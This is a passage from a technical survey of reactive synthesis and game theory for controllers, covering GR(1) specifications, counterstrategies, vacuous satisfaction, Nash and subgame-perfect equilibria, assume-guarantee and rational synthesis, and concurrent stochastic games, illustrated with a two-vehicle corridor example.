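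Later researchers reduced the computation needed by changing the specification or the method. Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, wrote a more compact specification and synthesised masters and slaves as well as the arbiter. According to Finkbeiner, follow-up work handled all 16 masters. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) found, in about an hour, a single 14-state component design that works for any number of masters. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) let designers mix formulas with program-like code, and confirmed that it matters to reorder the decision diagrams while the tool builds the strategy.

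Bloem and colleagues found the specification short and easy to change, but hard to write. ARM's standard left many details open, and ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in an early version of the specification. The researchers report that mistakes usually showed up at once, because the specification became unrealisable or the arbiter behaved nonsensically, but that their causes were much harder to find.

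### When no controller exists

When a specification is unrealisable, the environment has a winning strategy, called a *counterstrategy*. A designer can play against it to find out what the specification is missing.

Without assumptions, B has a simple counterstrategy in the corridor, which is to wait while A is outside and drive in as soon as A is inside. The designer may decide that no real driver would do this and add the assumption that B never enters while A is inside.

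The specification is still unrealisable. In the new counterstrategy, B enters the corridor at the first opportunity and never leaves. A can get in once, by entering on the first move, but then it must either stay inside for ever or leave and be permanently blocked from re-entering. This suggests the second assumption, that B is outside infinitely often, which makes the specification realisable.

A counterstrategy shows one way the environment can make the controller fail, but the designer has to judge whether the real environment could behave that way. An assumption that excludes too much behaviour makes synthesis easier but the controller less reliable. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) therefore looks for the weakest assumptions under which a controller exists. It also considers assumptions that the environment can ensure, and gives an algorithm for finding the best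 of these.

### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

An implication is true whenever its first part is false. A controller can therefore satisfy a GR(1) specification by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions.

Suppose the designer of the corridor knows that B makes regular deliveries and adds the assumption GF *b*, that B is inside infinitely often. A can now enter on its first move and stay forever. B may not enter while A is inside, so GF *b* is false, the specification doesn't require A to leave, and the controller satisfies it by blocking the corridor.

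GR(1) tools already close part of this loophole. Bloem and colleagues use a *strict* reading of the implication, in which the controller must obey its own safety guarantees for as long as the environment obeys its safety assumptions. In one of their examples, the environment must keep a signal *x* on and make *x* and *y* equal infinitely often. The controller must keep *y* equal to *x* and switch *y* off infinitely often, which is impossible while *x* stays on. Under the ordinary reading, the controller can win by always setting *y* to the opposite of *x*, which breaks its own safety guarantee but also makes the environment's goal impossible. Under the strict reading, the specification is unrealisable. The strict reading doesn't help in the corridor, though, because a vehicle that parks inside for ever breaks no safety rule.

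Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) found in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that slugs, an established tool, regularly produced controllers that satisfied the specification by stopping the environment from meeting its assumptions. In their example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of three columns and two rows, and both can change rows only in the middle column. The robot has to visit two opposite corners infinitely often, and the specification assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. The controller from slugs waited for the obstacle to move to the upper row, then parked the robot on the obstacle's lower goal for ever. If the obstacle did not move at the start, the robot parked in the middle passage instead.

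To fix this, Majumdar and colleagues require a *non-conflicting* strategy, meaning that after every finite history the environment can still continue in some way that meets all its recurring assumptions. An LTL formula cannot express this requirement, because it concerns the other ways a run could have continued as well as the run itself. They therefore change the algorithm by adding a fourth fixed point inside the other three, which allows the controller to wait only where the play still has a path towards the goal. In the corridor, the strategy of entering and then leaving is non-conflicting, because B can enter each time A has left.

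The bound on symbolic steps stays the same, but the new algorithm's controllers were larger and took longer to compute. In a maze with 3 columns and 20 rows, the usual algorithm took 21 seconds to find a 64-state controller that blocked the obstacle, while the new one took 201 seconds and produced a controller with 5,799 states. Much of the size difference arises because blocking is a simple strategy. When the obstacle could jump over the robot, so that blocking no longer worked, the usual algorithm's controller had 3,926 states and the new one's had 6,000.

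A non-conflicting strategy leaves the environment at least one way to meet its assumptions, but the real environment may not be able to use it. For example, if the obstacle has to recharge in the lower left corner before it continues, the robot may block the obstacle by leaving only the upper route open.

### GR(1) research in 2026

The implication also means that a controller may abandon every guarantee once a single assumption fails, a problem that *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) addresses. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot must keep visiting every room, assuming that every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut, the specification no longer requires the robot to clean anything.

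Krishna and colleagues' method computes a library of non-conflicting strategies in advance, one for each subset of the assumptions. Each strategy achieves as many guarantees as possible when only that subset holds. While the system runs, a monitor estimates how likely each assumption, such as a door continuing to open, is to hold, and the controller chooses strategies at random with probabilities based on these estimates. They prove that the controller settles on the best strategy for the assumptions that do hold. In their tests this took a few hundred steps, and their tool finished cases on which a direct combination of earlier methods ran out of time.

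The proof assumes a less hostile environment than the usual game does. The set of doors that keep opening must not depend on how the robot moves, provided the robot doesn't block them, and the time between openings must have some fixed limit. The library of strategies also doubles with each added assumption, so ten assumptions require 1,024.

Other work from 2026 is about writing and checking specifications. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) considers how to audit synthesised robot supervisors, since a tool can report success on a specification that does not capture what the designer wanted. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) allows conditions on numerical variables as well as true-or-false propositions, and reduces them to problems for a constraint solver. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) represents a specification as a set of separate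 assumptions and guarantees, which makes each one easier to reason about.

*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) infers specifications from recorded runs, each with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. To keep synthesis manageable, it restricts recurring guarantees to propositions that the controller sets. The corridor example meets this restriction because A controls *a*. The AMBA fairness guarantee does not, because it mentions the masters' requests as well as the arbiter's choice, so a designer would have to rewrite it with a helper proposition.

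## Several players with goals of their own

A controller can meet its specification while preventing another vehicle from meeting its own, like the one that parked A in the corridor for ever and shut B out. In *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) note that this problem does not arise if the other player can enforce its own objective whatever happens, which B cannot do.

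B's driver wants to keep making deliveries, but the designer's assumption treated those deliveries as a fact about the environment. So suppose B has an objective like A's. It must never crash, and it must enter the corridor infinitely often, which also means leaving infinitely often. Let α be A's objective and β be B's. The arena is unchanged and has no assumptions, so either vehicle can still ram the other.

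One pair of strategies satisfies both objectives. Each vehicle waits while the other is inside, enters when the corridor is empty, and leaves on its next turn. From the start, A enters, B waits, A leaves, B enters, A waits, B leaves, and these six moves repeat. A's designer can build only A's half of this *turn-taking* pair and so needs a reason to expect that B will cooperate.

### What coalitions can achieve

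The most cautious approach treats all the other players as one coalition whose only goal is to defeat the controller. It needs no new algorithms, because a game against any number of united opponents is a two-player game. In the corridor, A then loses from every state, as before. B would also lose if it treated A as hostile, because A can ram B whenever B is inside. In the earlier games, one player always won because the two objectives were exact opposites. The drivers' objectives are not exact opposites, and each driver can stop the other from winning, so neither can win alone.

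*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) states what groups of players can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that the players in coalition C have strategies that together ensure ψ, whatever everyone else does. ATL allows one temporal operator after each coalition, and its extension ATL* allows any LTL formula there. In the corridor:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬(*a* ∧ *b*) is true, because A can stay outside.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ α and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ β are both false.
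- ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ (α ∧ β) is true, because the two vehicles can take turns.

Checking an ATL* formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, like LTL synthesis. The last formula describes what A and B could do if one designer programmed both of them, but it doesn't show that either driver has a reason to do it.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) adds long-run averages to ATL*, so that a formula can require one strategy to meet both a temporal objective and a performance target. In Najib's example, two warehouse robots carry pallets together from a left and a right loading bay, while other traffic may block the aisle. Each delivery earns 4 points for the production line it serves, and each blockage or disagreement takes 1 point from each line. The robots must serve both bays infinitely often. If traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, the best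 average the robots can guarantee to both lines is 1/3 of a point per step, which they achieve by alternating between the bays. Serving only one bay can earn its line more but abandons the other, so checking the temporal objective and the performance target separately could mislead a designer. With a target for a single average, the worst-case complexity is the same as for ATL*.

A team may have more goals than members. *Coverage Games* (Kupferman and Shenwald, 2026) considers teams such as patrol robots that must together keep visiting every critical location. Each agent produces its own play against a disruptor, which has to use the same strategy against all of them, and the team wins if every goal is met in at least one play. If there are as many agents as goals, each agent can take one. With fewer agents, the designer cannot always divide the goals in advance, because the right division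 may depend on what the disruptor does. In some of these games, neither side has a winning strategy. Deciding whether the team has one is PSPACE-complete, so it can be done with polynomial memory but, as far as anyone knows, may take exponential time. If the number of goals is fixed, it takes only polynomial time.

ATL cannot compare one strategy with another. *Strategy logic* can, because it gives strategies names. Let β(x, y) mean that β holds when A follows strategy x and B follows strategy y. The formula

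∀y′ ( β(x, y′) → β(x, y) )

then means that B cannot gain by abandoning y while A keeps to x. If A cannot gain by abandoning x either, the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by departing alone. The cost of strategy logic depends on how often a formula switches between "for some" and "for every". In the version that Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, developed, a formula with one switch takes doubly exponential time, and each further switch adds another exponential.

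### Equilibria that rest on punishment

Bruyère's *Synthesis of Equilibria in Infinite-Duration Games on Graphs* compares a Nash equilibrium to a contract that nobody wants to break as long as the others keep it. In a game on a graph, the threat of punishment enforces the contract. The players follow an agreed play, and if one departs from it, the others keep that player's payoff as low as they can for the rest of the game. With objectives like those in the corridor, a player's payoff is 1 if the objective holds and 0 if it fails.

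Equilibria can be computed in three steps:

1. For each player, solve the two-player game in which all the others unite against that player. This gives each state a value, which is the best payoff that the player who moves there can guarantee.
2. Look for a play in which every player gets at least the value of each state where that player moves.
3. Build strategies that follow this play and that switch to the coalition's strategy from step 1 against the first player who departs from it.

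A player who departs from the agreed play at some state then gets at most the value of that state, which is no more than they would have got by staying. Conversely, if a play gives a player less than the value of one of their own states along it, they gain by departing there. The method requires payoffs that do not depend on how the play began. The corridor meets this condition once its states record whether a crash has happened.

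Every parity game has a Nash equilibrium. Deciding whether a game has one in which particular players win is NP-complete, so a solver can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly.

A game can have several equilibria. In one of Bruyère's examples, player 2 first chooses left or right. If player 2 chooses left, player 1 decides whether both players get 2 or both get 0. If player 2 chooses right, both get 1. In one equilibrium, player 2 chooses left and both get 2. In another, player 1 plans to choose 0 for both if player 2 goes left, so player 2 chooses right and both get 1.

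The corridor has many more equilibria. Each driver can defeat the other from every state, so every value is 0 and every play passes the test in step 2. Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium outcome. So is the play in which A goes in and out for ever while B waits, because A threatens to ram B if B enters. Even the play in which A enters and B rams it at once is an equilibrium outcome, because A would gain nothing by waiting if B planned to ram it on any later entry. Harsher punishments can sustain more plays as equilibrium outcomes. A designer who asks only for an equilibrium may get any of these, and drivers who follow different equilibria may end up in none of them.

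Punishing a player by crashing is a serious defect in a safety-critical system. If both drivers keep to their strategies, A enters and leaves the corridor while B waits, and nobody crashes. But if B enters by mistake, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, A's controller punishes B by driving into the occupied corridor. The designer can prevent this by deleting A's move into an occupied corridor before computing the equilibrium. A can then punish B by waiting for it to leave, then entering the corridor and parking there for ever. This controller never causes a crash, although B can still ram A.

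### Empty threats

Fisman and colleagues use the ultimatum game to show a flaw in many such punishments. The first player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the second accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second rejects it, both get nothing. The players are in a Nash equilibrium if the first demands everything and the second plans to reject every offer. But if the first did offer something, the second would do better to accept. The plan to reject is an *empty threat*, because carrying it out would hurt the player who made it.

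A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes empty threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce. In Bruyère's left-or-right game, player 1 would have to answer left with 2, so player 2 chooses left, which rules out the second equilibrium.

The *negotiation function* finds the plays that subgame-perfect equilibria can produce. It repeats step 1, but the coalition may use only punishments that leave its own members with at least their current values. This restriction can only raise the values, and the calculation repeats until they stop changing. In the left-or-right game, the first round gives player 2's opening state the value 1, because player 1 could answer left with 0. It also gives player 1's state after left the value 2. Player 1 may therefore no longer choose 0 there in the second round, so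 the value of the opening state rises to 2. Only the play that begins with left still passes the test.

Under the original objectives, subgame perfection excludes no equilibria in the corridor, because a crash counts as no worse than waiting for ever. If each driver plans to ram the other on sight, neither can ever get through, so neither loses anything by ramming and the threats are credible. Suppose the designer instead gives a driver 1 for getting through for ever, 0 for staying safe without doing so, and −1 for a crash. A driver with the other vehicle in front of it can then always secure 0 by staying outside, so ramming is no longer a credible threat and no subgame-perfect equilibrium relies on it.

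However, parking for ever remains a credible threat. If both drivers plan to stay in the corridor once they are inside, neither gains by leaving first. So if any entry by B would set off this standoff, A can still go in and out for ever while B waits. Subgame perfection now rules out the crashes but still allows B to starve.

Every parity game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but some mean-payoff games have none. Bruyère gives an example in which two players take turns and either can end the contest. If player 1 ends it, both average 1 from then on. If player 2 ends it, both average 2. If neither ends it, player 1 averages 0 and player 2 averages 3. Whenever player 1 plans to end the contest, player 2 prefers to end it just before, so player 1 gains by waiting. But if player 1 plans never to end it, player 2 never ends it either, and player 1 would have done better to end it.

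In *The Weak Negotiation Function*, Brice (2026) therefore studies *weak* subgame-perfect equilibria, which only have to rule out profitable deviations that change finitely many decisions. Every mean-payoff game has such an equilibrium. Brice adapts the negotiation function to them and proves that deciding whether one exists with payoffs in given ranges is NP-complete.

Punishment usually requires memory, because the players must remember who departed from the agreed play. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) proves that memory is unnecessary in turn-based games where each player has a reachability, safety or simple recurring objective, provided that players may choose moves at random. Its algorithm finds a memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium in polynomial time.

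An example with six players in a circle shows why they need randomness. The players pass a token to their neighbours. Three of them want it to leave their neighbourhood, and the three between them want it to stay in theirs. Whatever fixed direction each player chooses, at least one would gain by changing direction.

The algorithm finds some equilibrium, but not necessarily one in which a particular player wins. With reachability or safety objectives, deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete for Nash equilibria and PSPACE-complete for subgame-perfect ones. When players move simultaneously, a game with reachability objectives may have no Nash equilibrium.

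### Assume-guarantee synthesis

Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (2007), construct controllers for several components at once. For the corridor, their rule requires a pair of strategies with three properties:

- Together, the strategies satisfy both α and β.
- A's strategy ensures β → α, whatever B does.
- B's strategy ensures α → β, whatever A does.

A controller that parks in the corridor fails the first condition, but the turn-taking pair meets all three. If B keeps getting through without a crash, it must keep leaving, and each time it leaves, A moves next and can enter. The same holds with A and B exchanged.

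Chatterjee and Henzinger's main example is *mutual exclusion*, where two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Whenever a process requests the resource, it must eventually get it. A scheduler decides which process moves next and must give both infinitely many turns. Each process raises a flag to make a request, and a shared variable records whose turn it is. The researchers left open whether a process may stop making requests and the condition under which it waits, with eight candidate conditions for each process.

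If the processes cooperate fully, one solution is that each hands the turn to the other, waits until it comes back, and makes a new request each time it finishes. This is fragile, because if one process stops making requests, the other waits forever. If the processes are fully hostile, no solution exists, because one can ignore the flags and use the resource at the same time as the other.

Under the assume-guarantee rule, the only waiting condition that works is for a process to wait while the other's flag is up and it is the other's turn. This gives Peterson's protocol, a standard solution to the problem. With any of the seven other conditions, the second process and the scheduler can make the first process fail while the second still meets its own objective. The researchers had already supplied the flags, the turn variable and the order of the steps, so the method only had to find the waiting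 condition. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) later applied the rule to protocols for exchanging signatures and obtained one that resists attacks by either party, provided both can reach a trusted third party.

The rule rests on *secure equilibria*, introduced by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski (2004) in *Games with Secure Equilibria*. In a secure equilibrium, each player wants first to meet its own objective and then, if possible, to make the other player fail. In the corridor, the play in which A goes in and out while B waits for ever is not secure, because B has already failed and would rather ram A so that A fails too. Turn-taking is secure, because neither driver can harm the other without failing as well. Mutual failure is also secure, but both drivers prefer turn-taking. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that every two-player game of this kind has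 one best combination of payoffs among its secure equilibria, whereas the best Nash equilibria may favour different players.

The 2007 algorithm finds a solution for two processes and a scheduler by solving a series of two-sided games. It first finds the states where one process can win alone. Among these, it deletes the states where that process and the scheduler can also make the other process fail. It then checks whether the two processes can jointly meet their objectives in the rest of the graph. The corridor needs no scheduler. Neither driver can win alone there, so the algorithm deletes nothing and both succeed from all six crash-free states. These games can be very large, so Chatterjee and Henzinger also give rules for solving smaller abstract versions, with a separate abstraction for each process.

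Assume-guarantee synthesis has two weaknesses in the corridor. First, a crash makes both objectives false, so the implication β → α permits A to ram B as a punishment, and the designer again has to forbid this separately. Second, the two strategies must come from the same solution. If A waits for B to go through once before it starts taking turns, this works with a B that takes turns from the start, and the same is true with the roles swapped. But if the designers of the two vehicles each choose the waiting strategy, both vehicles wait for ever.

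### Rational synthesis

In *rational synthesis*, the designer builds only the system, and the environment consists of agents with known objectives. Fisman and colleagues give the example of two agents in a peer-to-peer network. Each wants to download infinitely often, which it can do only while the other uploads, and neither gains anything from uploading. Against a hostile partner, an agent cannot guarantee even one download. But if it uploads once and then copies its partner's previous action, the partner can reach its own goal only if the first agent reaches its goal too.

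Fisman and colleagues look for a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for each agent. The resulting play must satisfy the system's objective, and the agents' strategies must form an equilibrium once the system's strategy is fixed. This version is *cooperative* because it assumes the agents will follow the suggestions.

In the corridor, the turn-taking pair is a cooperative solution. Another is a controller that drives A in and out and rams B if B enters, paired with the suggestion that B should wait for ever. B fails against this controller whatever it does, so it has no incentive to disobey the suggestion, but also none to obey it, and it would do no worse by ramming A.

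Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi later introduced the *non-cooperative* version, in which the system's objective must hold for every equilibrium the agents might choose. The ramming controller fails this requirement because every strategy for B is an equilibrium response to it, including one that causes a crash. The turn-taking controller meets it because B can achieve β against that controller, so a rational B will do so, and B can keep getting through only if it leaves the corridor free for A.

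Cooperative rational synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria. Ordinary LTL synthesis has the same worst-case complexity and is the special case in which every outcome satisfies the agent's goal. For parity games, Bruyère reports that the non-cooperative problem with Nash equilibria is PSPACE-hard and can be solved in exponential time. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) extends the analysis to subgame-perfect equilibria, in which agents make no empty threats.

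Both versions assume that the agents know the system's strategy and respond to it. They also assume that each agent acts alone, since a Nash equilibrium does not rule out two agents gaining by changing their strategies together. For agents that can collaborate, Bruyère describes an alternative that treats the environment as one player with several objectives. This player may choose any response that it cannot improve on for one objective without losing another, and the system must succeed against all such responses.

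### Ruling out bad strategies

Brenguier and colleagues assume only that each player avoids dominated strategies, not that the players agree on an equilibrium. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every opponent that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. A strategy is *admissible* if no strategy dominates it. *Assume-admissible synthesis* looks for an admissible strategy for each player that wins against every admissible strategy of the others.

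In the corridor, B never rams A if it plays an admissible strategy, because ramming ensures that B fails, whereas if B waited, A might still let it through. Parking forever is inadmissible for the same reason, so B always leaves eventually. The turn-taking strategy for A therefore wins against every admissible strategy for B, and the mirror-image strategy wins for B.

Waiting for the other vehicle to go first is also an admissible strategy, because it succeeds if the other vehicle does so. But it fails if the other vehicle also waits, so assume-admissible synthesis rejects it as a solution. In general, any assume-admissible solution for one player works with any such solution for the others, a property Brenguier and colleagues call *rectangularity*. Different manufacturers can therefore design their vehicles separately, or replace one controller without changing the rest. Neither assume-guarantee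 synthesis nor rational synthesis based on equilibria has this property.

Deciding whether a solution exists takes polynomial time for Büchi objectives and is PSPACE-complete for Muller objectives. The result depends heavily on describing the other player's objective correctly. If B only had to be inside infinitely often, without having to leave, B could meet its objective by parking there forever, and no controller for A could get through.

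### Worst-case reasoning or rational players

Brenguier and colleagues call the assumption of a hostile environment "simple" and "sound". Under this assumption, the designer needs to know what the other players can do, but not what they want. This matters most when something goes wrong. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed may enter an occupied corridor without wanting to, and no theory of rational behaviour rules this out.

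One reason to assume rational players is that the worst-case approach finds no useful controller for problems like the corridor. Fisman and colleagues argue that the agents around a system usually have aims other than making it fail, and that a designer can use this. They give a published technical standard as an example of a setting that suits Nash equilibria. Programmers who implement a standard expect their programs to interact with others that follow it, and if the standard is an equilibrium, no programmer gains by departing from it alone.

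The designer could instead write assumptions about B's behaviour by hand, as in a GR(1) specification. A monitor can check some of these directly, such as the assumption that B never enters while A is inside. Objectives can explain why B would behave that way, but the designer then has to get B's objective right and judge which equilibrium or class of strategies to expect from B.

A designer can often use worst-case reasoning for safety and assume that the other players are rational for progress. In the corridor, this requires a change to the arena, such as a barrier that keeps B out while A is inside. If A also never enters an occupied corridor, nothing B does can cause a crash. A's progress still depends on B's goals, but if the designer is wrong about them, A waits safely outside.

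## Turn-based and concurrent moves

In the corridor so far, A and B have taken turns, and each driver has seen the other's last move before choosing. But two real vehicles can set off at the same moment. A *concurrent game* models this by having the players choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice.

*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) defines a concurrent game by a finite set of states and, for each state *s*, a set of moves Γ₁(*s*) for player 1 and Γ₂(*s*) for player 2. In each round, player 1 picks a move *a*, player 2 independently picks a move *b*, and a function p(*s*, *a*, *b*) gives the probability of each possible next state. The game is deterministic if, in every state, each pair of moves leads to a single next state with probability 1. A *turn-based game* is the special case in which, in every state, at most one player has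 more than one move.

To make the corridor concurrent, drop the turn from the name of each state, which leaves WW, WC, CW and the crash state CC. Suppose both drivers obey the rule that nobody enters while the other vehicle is inside. In WC only B then has a choice, and in CW only A has one. In WW, where both vehicles are waiting, both drivers have a choice:

| | B waits | B enters |
|---|---|---|
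| **A waits** | WW | WC |
| **A enters** | CW | CC (crash) |

The rule doesn't prevent this crash, because neither vehicle is in the corridor when the drivers choose. In the turn-based game, A could safely enter an empty corridor because B would see it there before moving. When moves are concurrent, B may enter in the same round, so A can never enter if it must be certain of avoiding a crash.

A signal that lets A move only in odd-numbered rounds and B only in even-numbered ones restores the original game. The signal has to control leaving as well as entering, because otherwise whichever vehicle got in first could shut the other out forever by entering in each of its own rounds and leaving in each of the other's. A right-of-way rule also works. If B must give way whenever both are waiting, B has only one move in WW and the game is turn-based again, though B needs another rule that lets it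 in when A chooses not to enter. With either the signal or the right-of-way rule, the guarantee now depends on B's driver obeying it.

### When the other player can predict the plan

In *matching pennies*, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Neither player has a choice that is certain to win, whereas in a turn-based parity game one of the players always has a winning strategy. But player 1 can toss the coin instead of choosing a side and win with probability 1/2 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can likewise toss its coin to ensure that player 1 wins with probability no higher than 1/2.

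Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, in *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games*, describe a version of matching pennies that repeats until the coins match. De Alfaro and colleagues illustrate the same idea with snowballs. Player 1 throws a snowball at the left or right window of a house while player 2 stands behind one of them, and they play again after every miss. Any fixed plan for player 1 fails, because player 2 can predict the next throw from the history and stand behind the other window. If player 1 chooses the window by tossing a fair coin, each throw hits with probability 1/2. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 1/1,024, and the probability of missing forever is 0.

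A *randomised strategy* assigns a probability to each available move after each history. Randomising helps in the snowball game because player 2 has to choose a window without knowing the result of the coin toss. It gives no advantage in turn-based reachability games.

### Hide or run

Another game from de Alfaro and colleagues shows that randomising sometimes brings a player's probability of winning arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. A runner hiding behind a small hill wants to get home dry, and a thrower has a single snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs while the thrower simultaneously waits or throws.

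- If the runner runs and the thrower waits, the runner gets home.
- If the runner runs and the thrower throws, the snowball hits the runner, who loses.
- If the runner hides and the thrower throws, the snowball is gone and the runner is safe.
- If the runner hides and the thrower waits, they play another round.

Suppose the runner runs with probability e in each round. The thrower can win only by throwing in the same round that the runner runs. Whichever round the thrower picks, the runner runs in it with probability e, so the runner gets home with probability at least 1 − e. If the thrower never throws, the runner eventually runs with probability 1.

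However, no strategy gets the runner home with probability exactly 1. If the runner's strategy is never to run while the snowball is unused, the thrower can wait forever. Otherwise, the thrower can wait for the first round in which the runner runs with positive probability and throw then, hitting the runner with that probability.

The thrower in this argument has to know the runner's strategy. Asadi, Brice and Henzinger (2026), in *Beyond Optimality*, show that the thrower can keep the runner's probability of winning below 1 even without this knowledge. The thrower secretly tosses a coin at the start. On heads it never throws, and on tails it throws with probability 1/2 in each round. A runner that never runs will wait for ever if the coin lands heads, and a runner that might run in some round may be hit in that round. The runner can still bring its probability of winning as close to 1 as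 it likes by waiting long enough before running.

The runner has to wait longer to keep the risk low. If the thrower waits, a runner who runs with probability e in each round needs 1/e rounds on average. At ten rounds per second, a one-in-a-million risk means an average of about 28 hours.

### Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning

These games separate three kinds of guarantee, which de Alfaro and colleagues define for a player who wants to reach a target:

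| Kind of winning | What the player can guarantee | Example | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | One strategy reaches the target in every play | A leaves the corridor from CW | At most the number of states |
| Almost-sure | One strategy reaches the target with probability 1 | Hitting player 2 at the window | No fixed limit, but a finite average |
| Limit-sure | For every ε > 0, some strategy reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε | Getting home in hide-or-run | No limit, even on the average |

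In a deterministic turn-based game, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning hold from the same states. If a turn-based game has random outcomes, almost-sure and limit-sure winning still coincide. All three can differ only in concurrent games.

De Alfaro and colleagues give algorithms that find the sure-winning states in linear time and the other two sets in quadratic time. The almost-sure algorithm first finds the states where player 2 can keep the play from ever reaching the target. It deletes them, along with any state from which player 1 cannot be sure of avoiding them. It then deletes every move that might take player 1 into a deleted state. With fewer moves, player 1 may be easier to confine, so the algorithm repeats these steps until nothing changes. Player 1 wins from the remaining states by choosing among the remaining moves with equal probability.

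In hide-or-run, the algorithm first deletes the state in which the runner is wet, and then the move "run", which might lead to that state. The thrower can now wait forever while the runner hides, so the algorithm also deletes the hiding place. In the window game, neither throw carries any risk, so the algorithm keeps both and player 1 wins almost surely.

In the corridor, a fully hostile B is worse for A than the thrower is for the runner, because B can enter more than once. Suppose B enters whenever both vehicles are waiting, and leaves again later. The first time A enters, B enters too and they crash. A has no chance of getting through safely, whatever probabilities it uses. If the designer knows that B has only one delivery left, the corridor becomes hide-or-run, with B's entry corresponding to the snowball throw. A can then get through once with probability at least 1 − e, but an e chance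 of a crash may still be unacceptable.

### Computing the value

The *value* of a state is the highest probability of success, or the highest expected reward, that player 1 can guarantee or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing. In *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) compute this value for concurrent games with random outcomes by solving a small game at each state.

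A *matrix game* has one row for each of player 1's moves and one column for each of player 2's. The entry zᵢⱼ is player 1's expected payoff when it plays row i against column j. Player 1 looks for probabilities x₁, …, xₗ that solve a linear program:

maximise v subject to x₁z₁ⱼ + … + xₗzₗⱼ ≥ v for every column j, with every xᵢ ≥ 0 and x₁ + … + xₗ = 1

The constraints mean that player 1 gets at least v on average against each of player 2's moves. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, player 2 can also choose moves with probabilities that limit player 1 to at most v on average.

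To find the chance of reaching a target within k rounds, the algorithm starts with 1 for target states and 0 for all others. It then solves the matrix game at every state k times, each time using the previous results as the payoffs of the next states. In hide-or-run, let v be the runner's value with one round fewer to play:

| | Thrower waits | Thrower throws |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner hides** | v | 1 |
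| **Runner runs** | 1 | 0 |

If the runner hides with probability x, it gets xv + (1 − x) against a thrower who waits and x against one who throws. The best x makes these equal, so x = 1/(2 − v), and this is also the new value. Starting from v = 0, the values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with k/(k + 1) after k rounds. With k rounds left, the runner should run with probability 1/(k + 1).

The values approach their limit of 1 slowly. After about 1,000 rounds, each further round changes the value by less than a millionth, yet the value is still a thousandth too low. Tools usually stop when the values have almost stopped changing, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

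### Equilibria with simultaneous moves

If the players have separate objectives, each state needs two payoff matrices, one per player, and the solver looks for a Nash equilibrium of this smaller game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Working backwards through the rounds makes the result subgame-perfect.

Their example of two users sharing a wireless channel resembles the corridor. Each user has enough energy for one transmission, and if both transmit at once, each transmission succeeds only with probability q. If both users only want to get their message through, there are two best equilibria. In each, one user waits for the other to transmit first, so both messages are certain to get through. If each user instead wants to be among the first to transmit, the only best equilibrium is for both to transmit immediately, and each succeeds with probability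 q.

When several equilibria have the same total payoff, PRISM-games picks the one that is best for player 1. This suits a designer who builds both controllers. But two manufacturers who each model their own vehicle as player 1 could end up with controllers that are both designed on the assumption that their own vehicle goes first.

In another case, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid and must swap places, while obstacles sometimes push them off course. On a 5 × 5 grid, one robot can achieve a 0.91 probability of reaching its corner without a crash if the other is hostile. If both follow the best equilibrium, they both arrive with probability 1.

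Equilibria take more work to compute. A solver may have to consider every combination of moves that the two players might mix, and with 16 moves each there are more than four billion. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' tool handled some models with over three million states within two hours, but in most of those states the players had no real choice. Where both players had choices in almost every state, the limit was hundreds of thousands of states for games with opposed objectives and tens of thousands for equilibria. The equilibrium method also requires each player's result to be settled eventually with probability 1, a condition the corridor's endless deliveries don't meet.

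### One system, two models, different answers

Kwiatkowska and colleagues built both turn-based and concurrent models of a futures market. Each month, an investor decides whether to invest and the market decides whether to bar the investor. The market cannot bar anyone in the first month or for two months in a row. Share prices then change at random.

With a single investor, simultaneous choices did not change the profit the investor could guarantee. The market had the same information as the investor and could already work out the best month to invest, so it learned nothing new from seeing the investor's decision.

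With two investors, the turn-based and concurrent models gave different results. Both investors earn less if they cash in during the same month, and the first investor's guarantee has to hold even if the second tries to reduce its profit. In the turn-based model, the first investor's best strategy over three months was to invest immediately, for an expected profit of 3.75. In the concurrent model, it could guarantee an expected profit of about 4.33 because the second investor could no longer be sure of picking the same month. To do so, it invested in the first month with probability 0.49 and otherwise usually waited until the second month.

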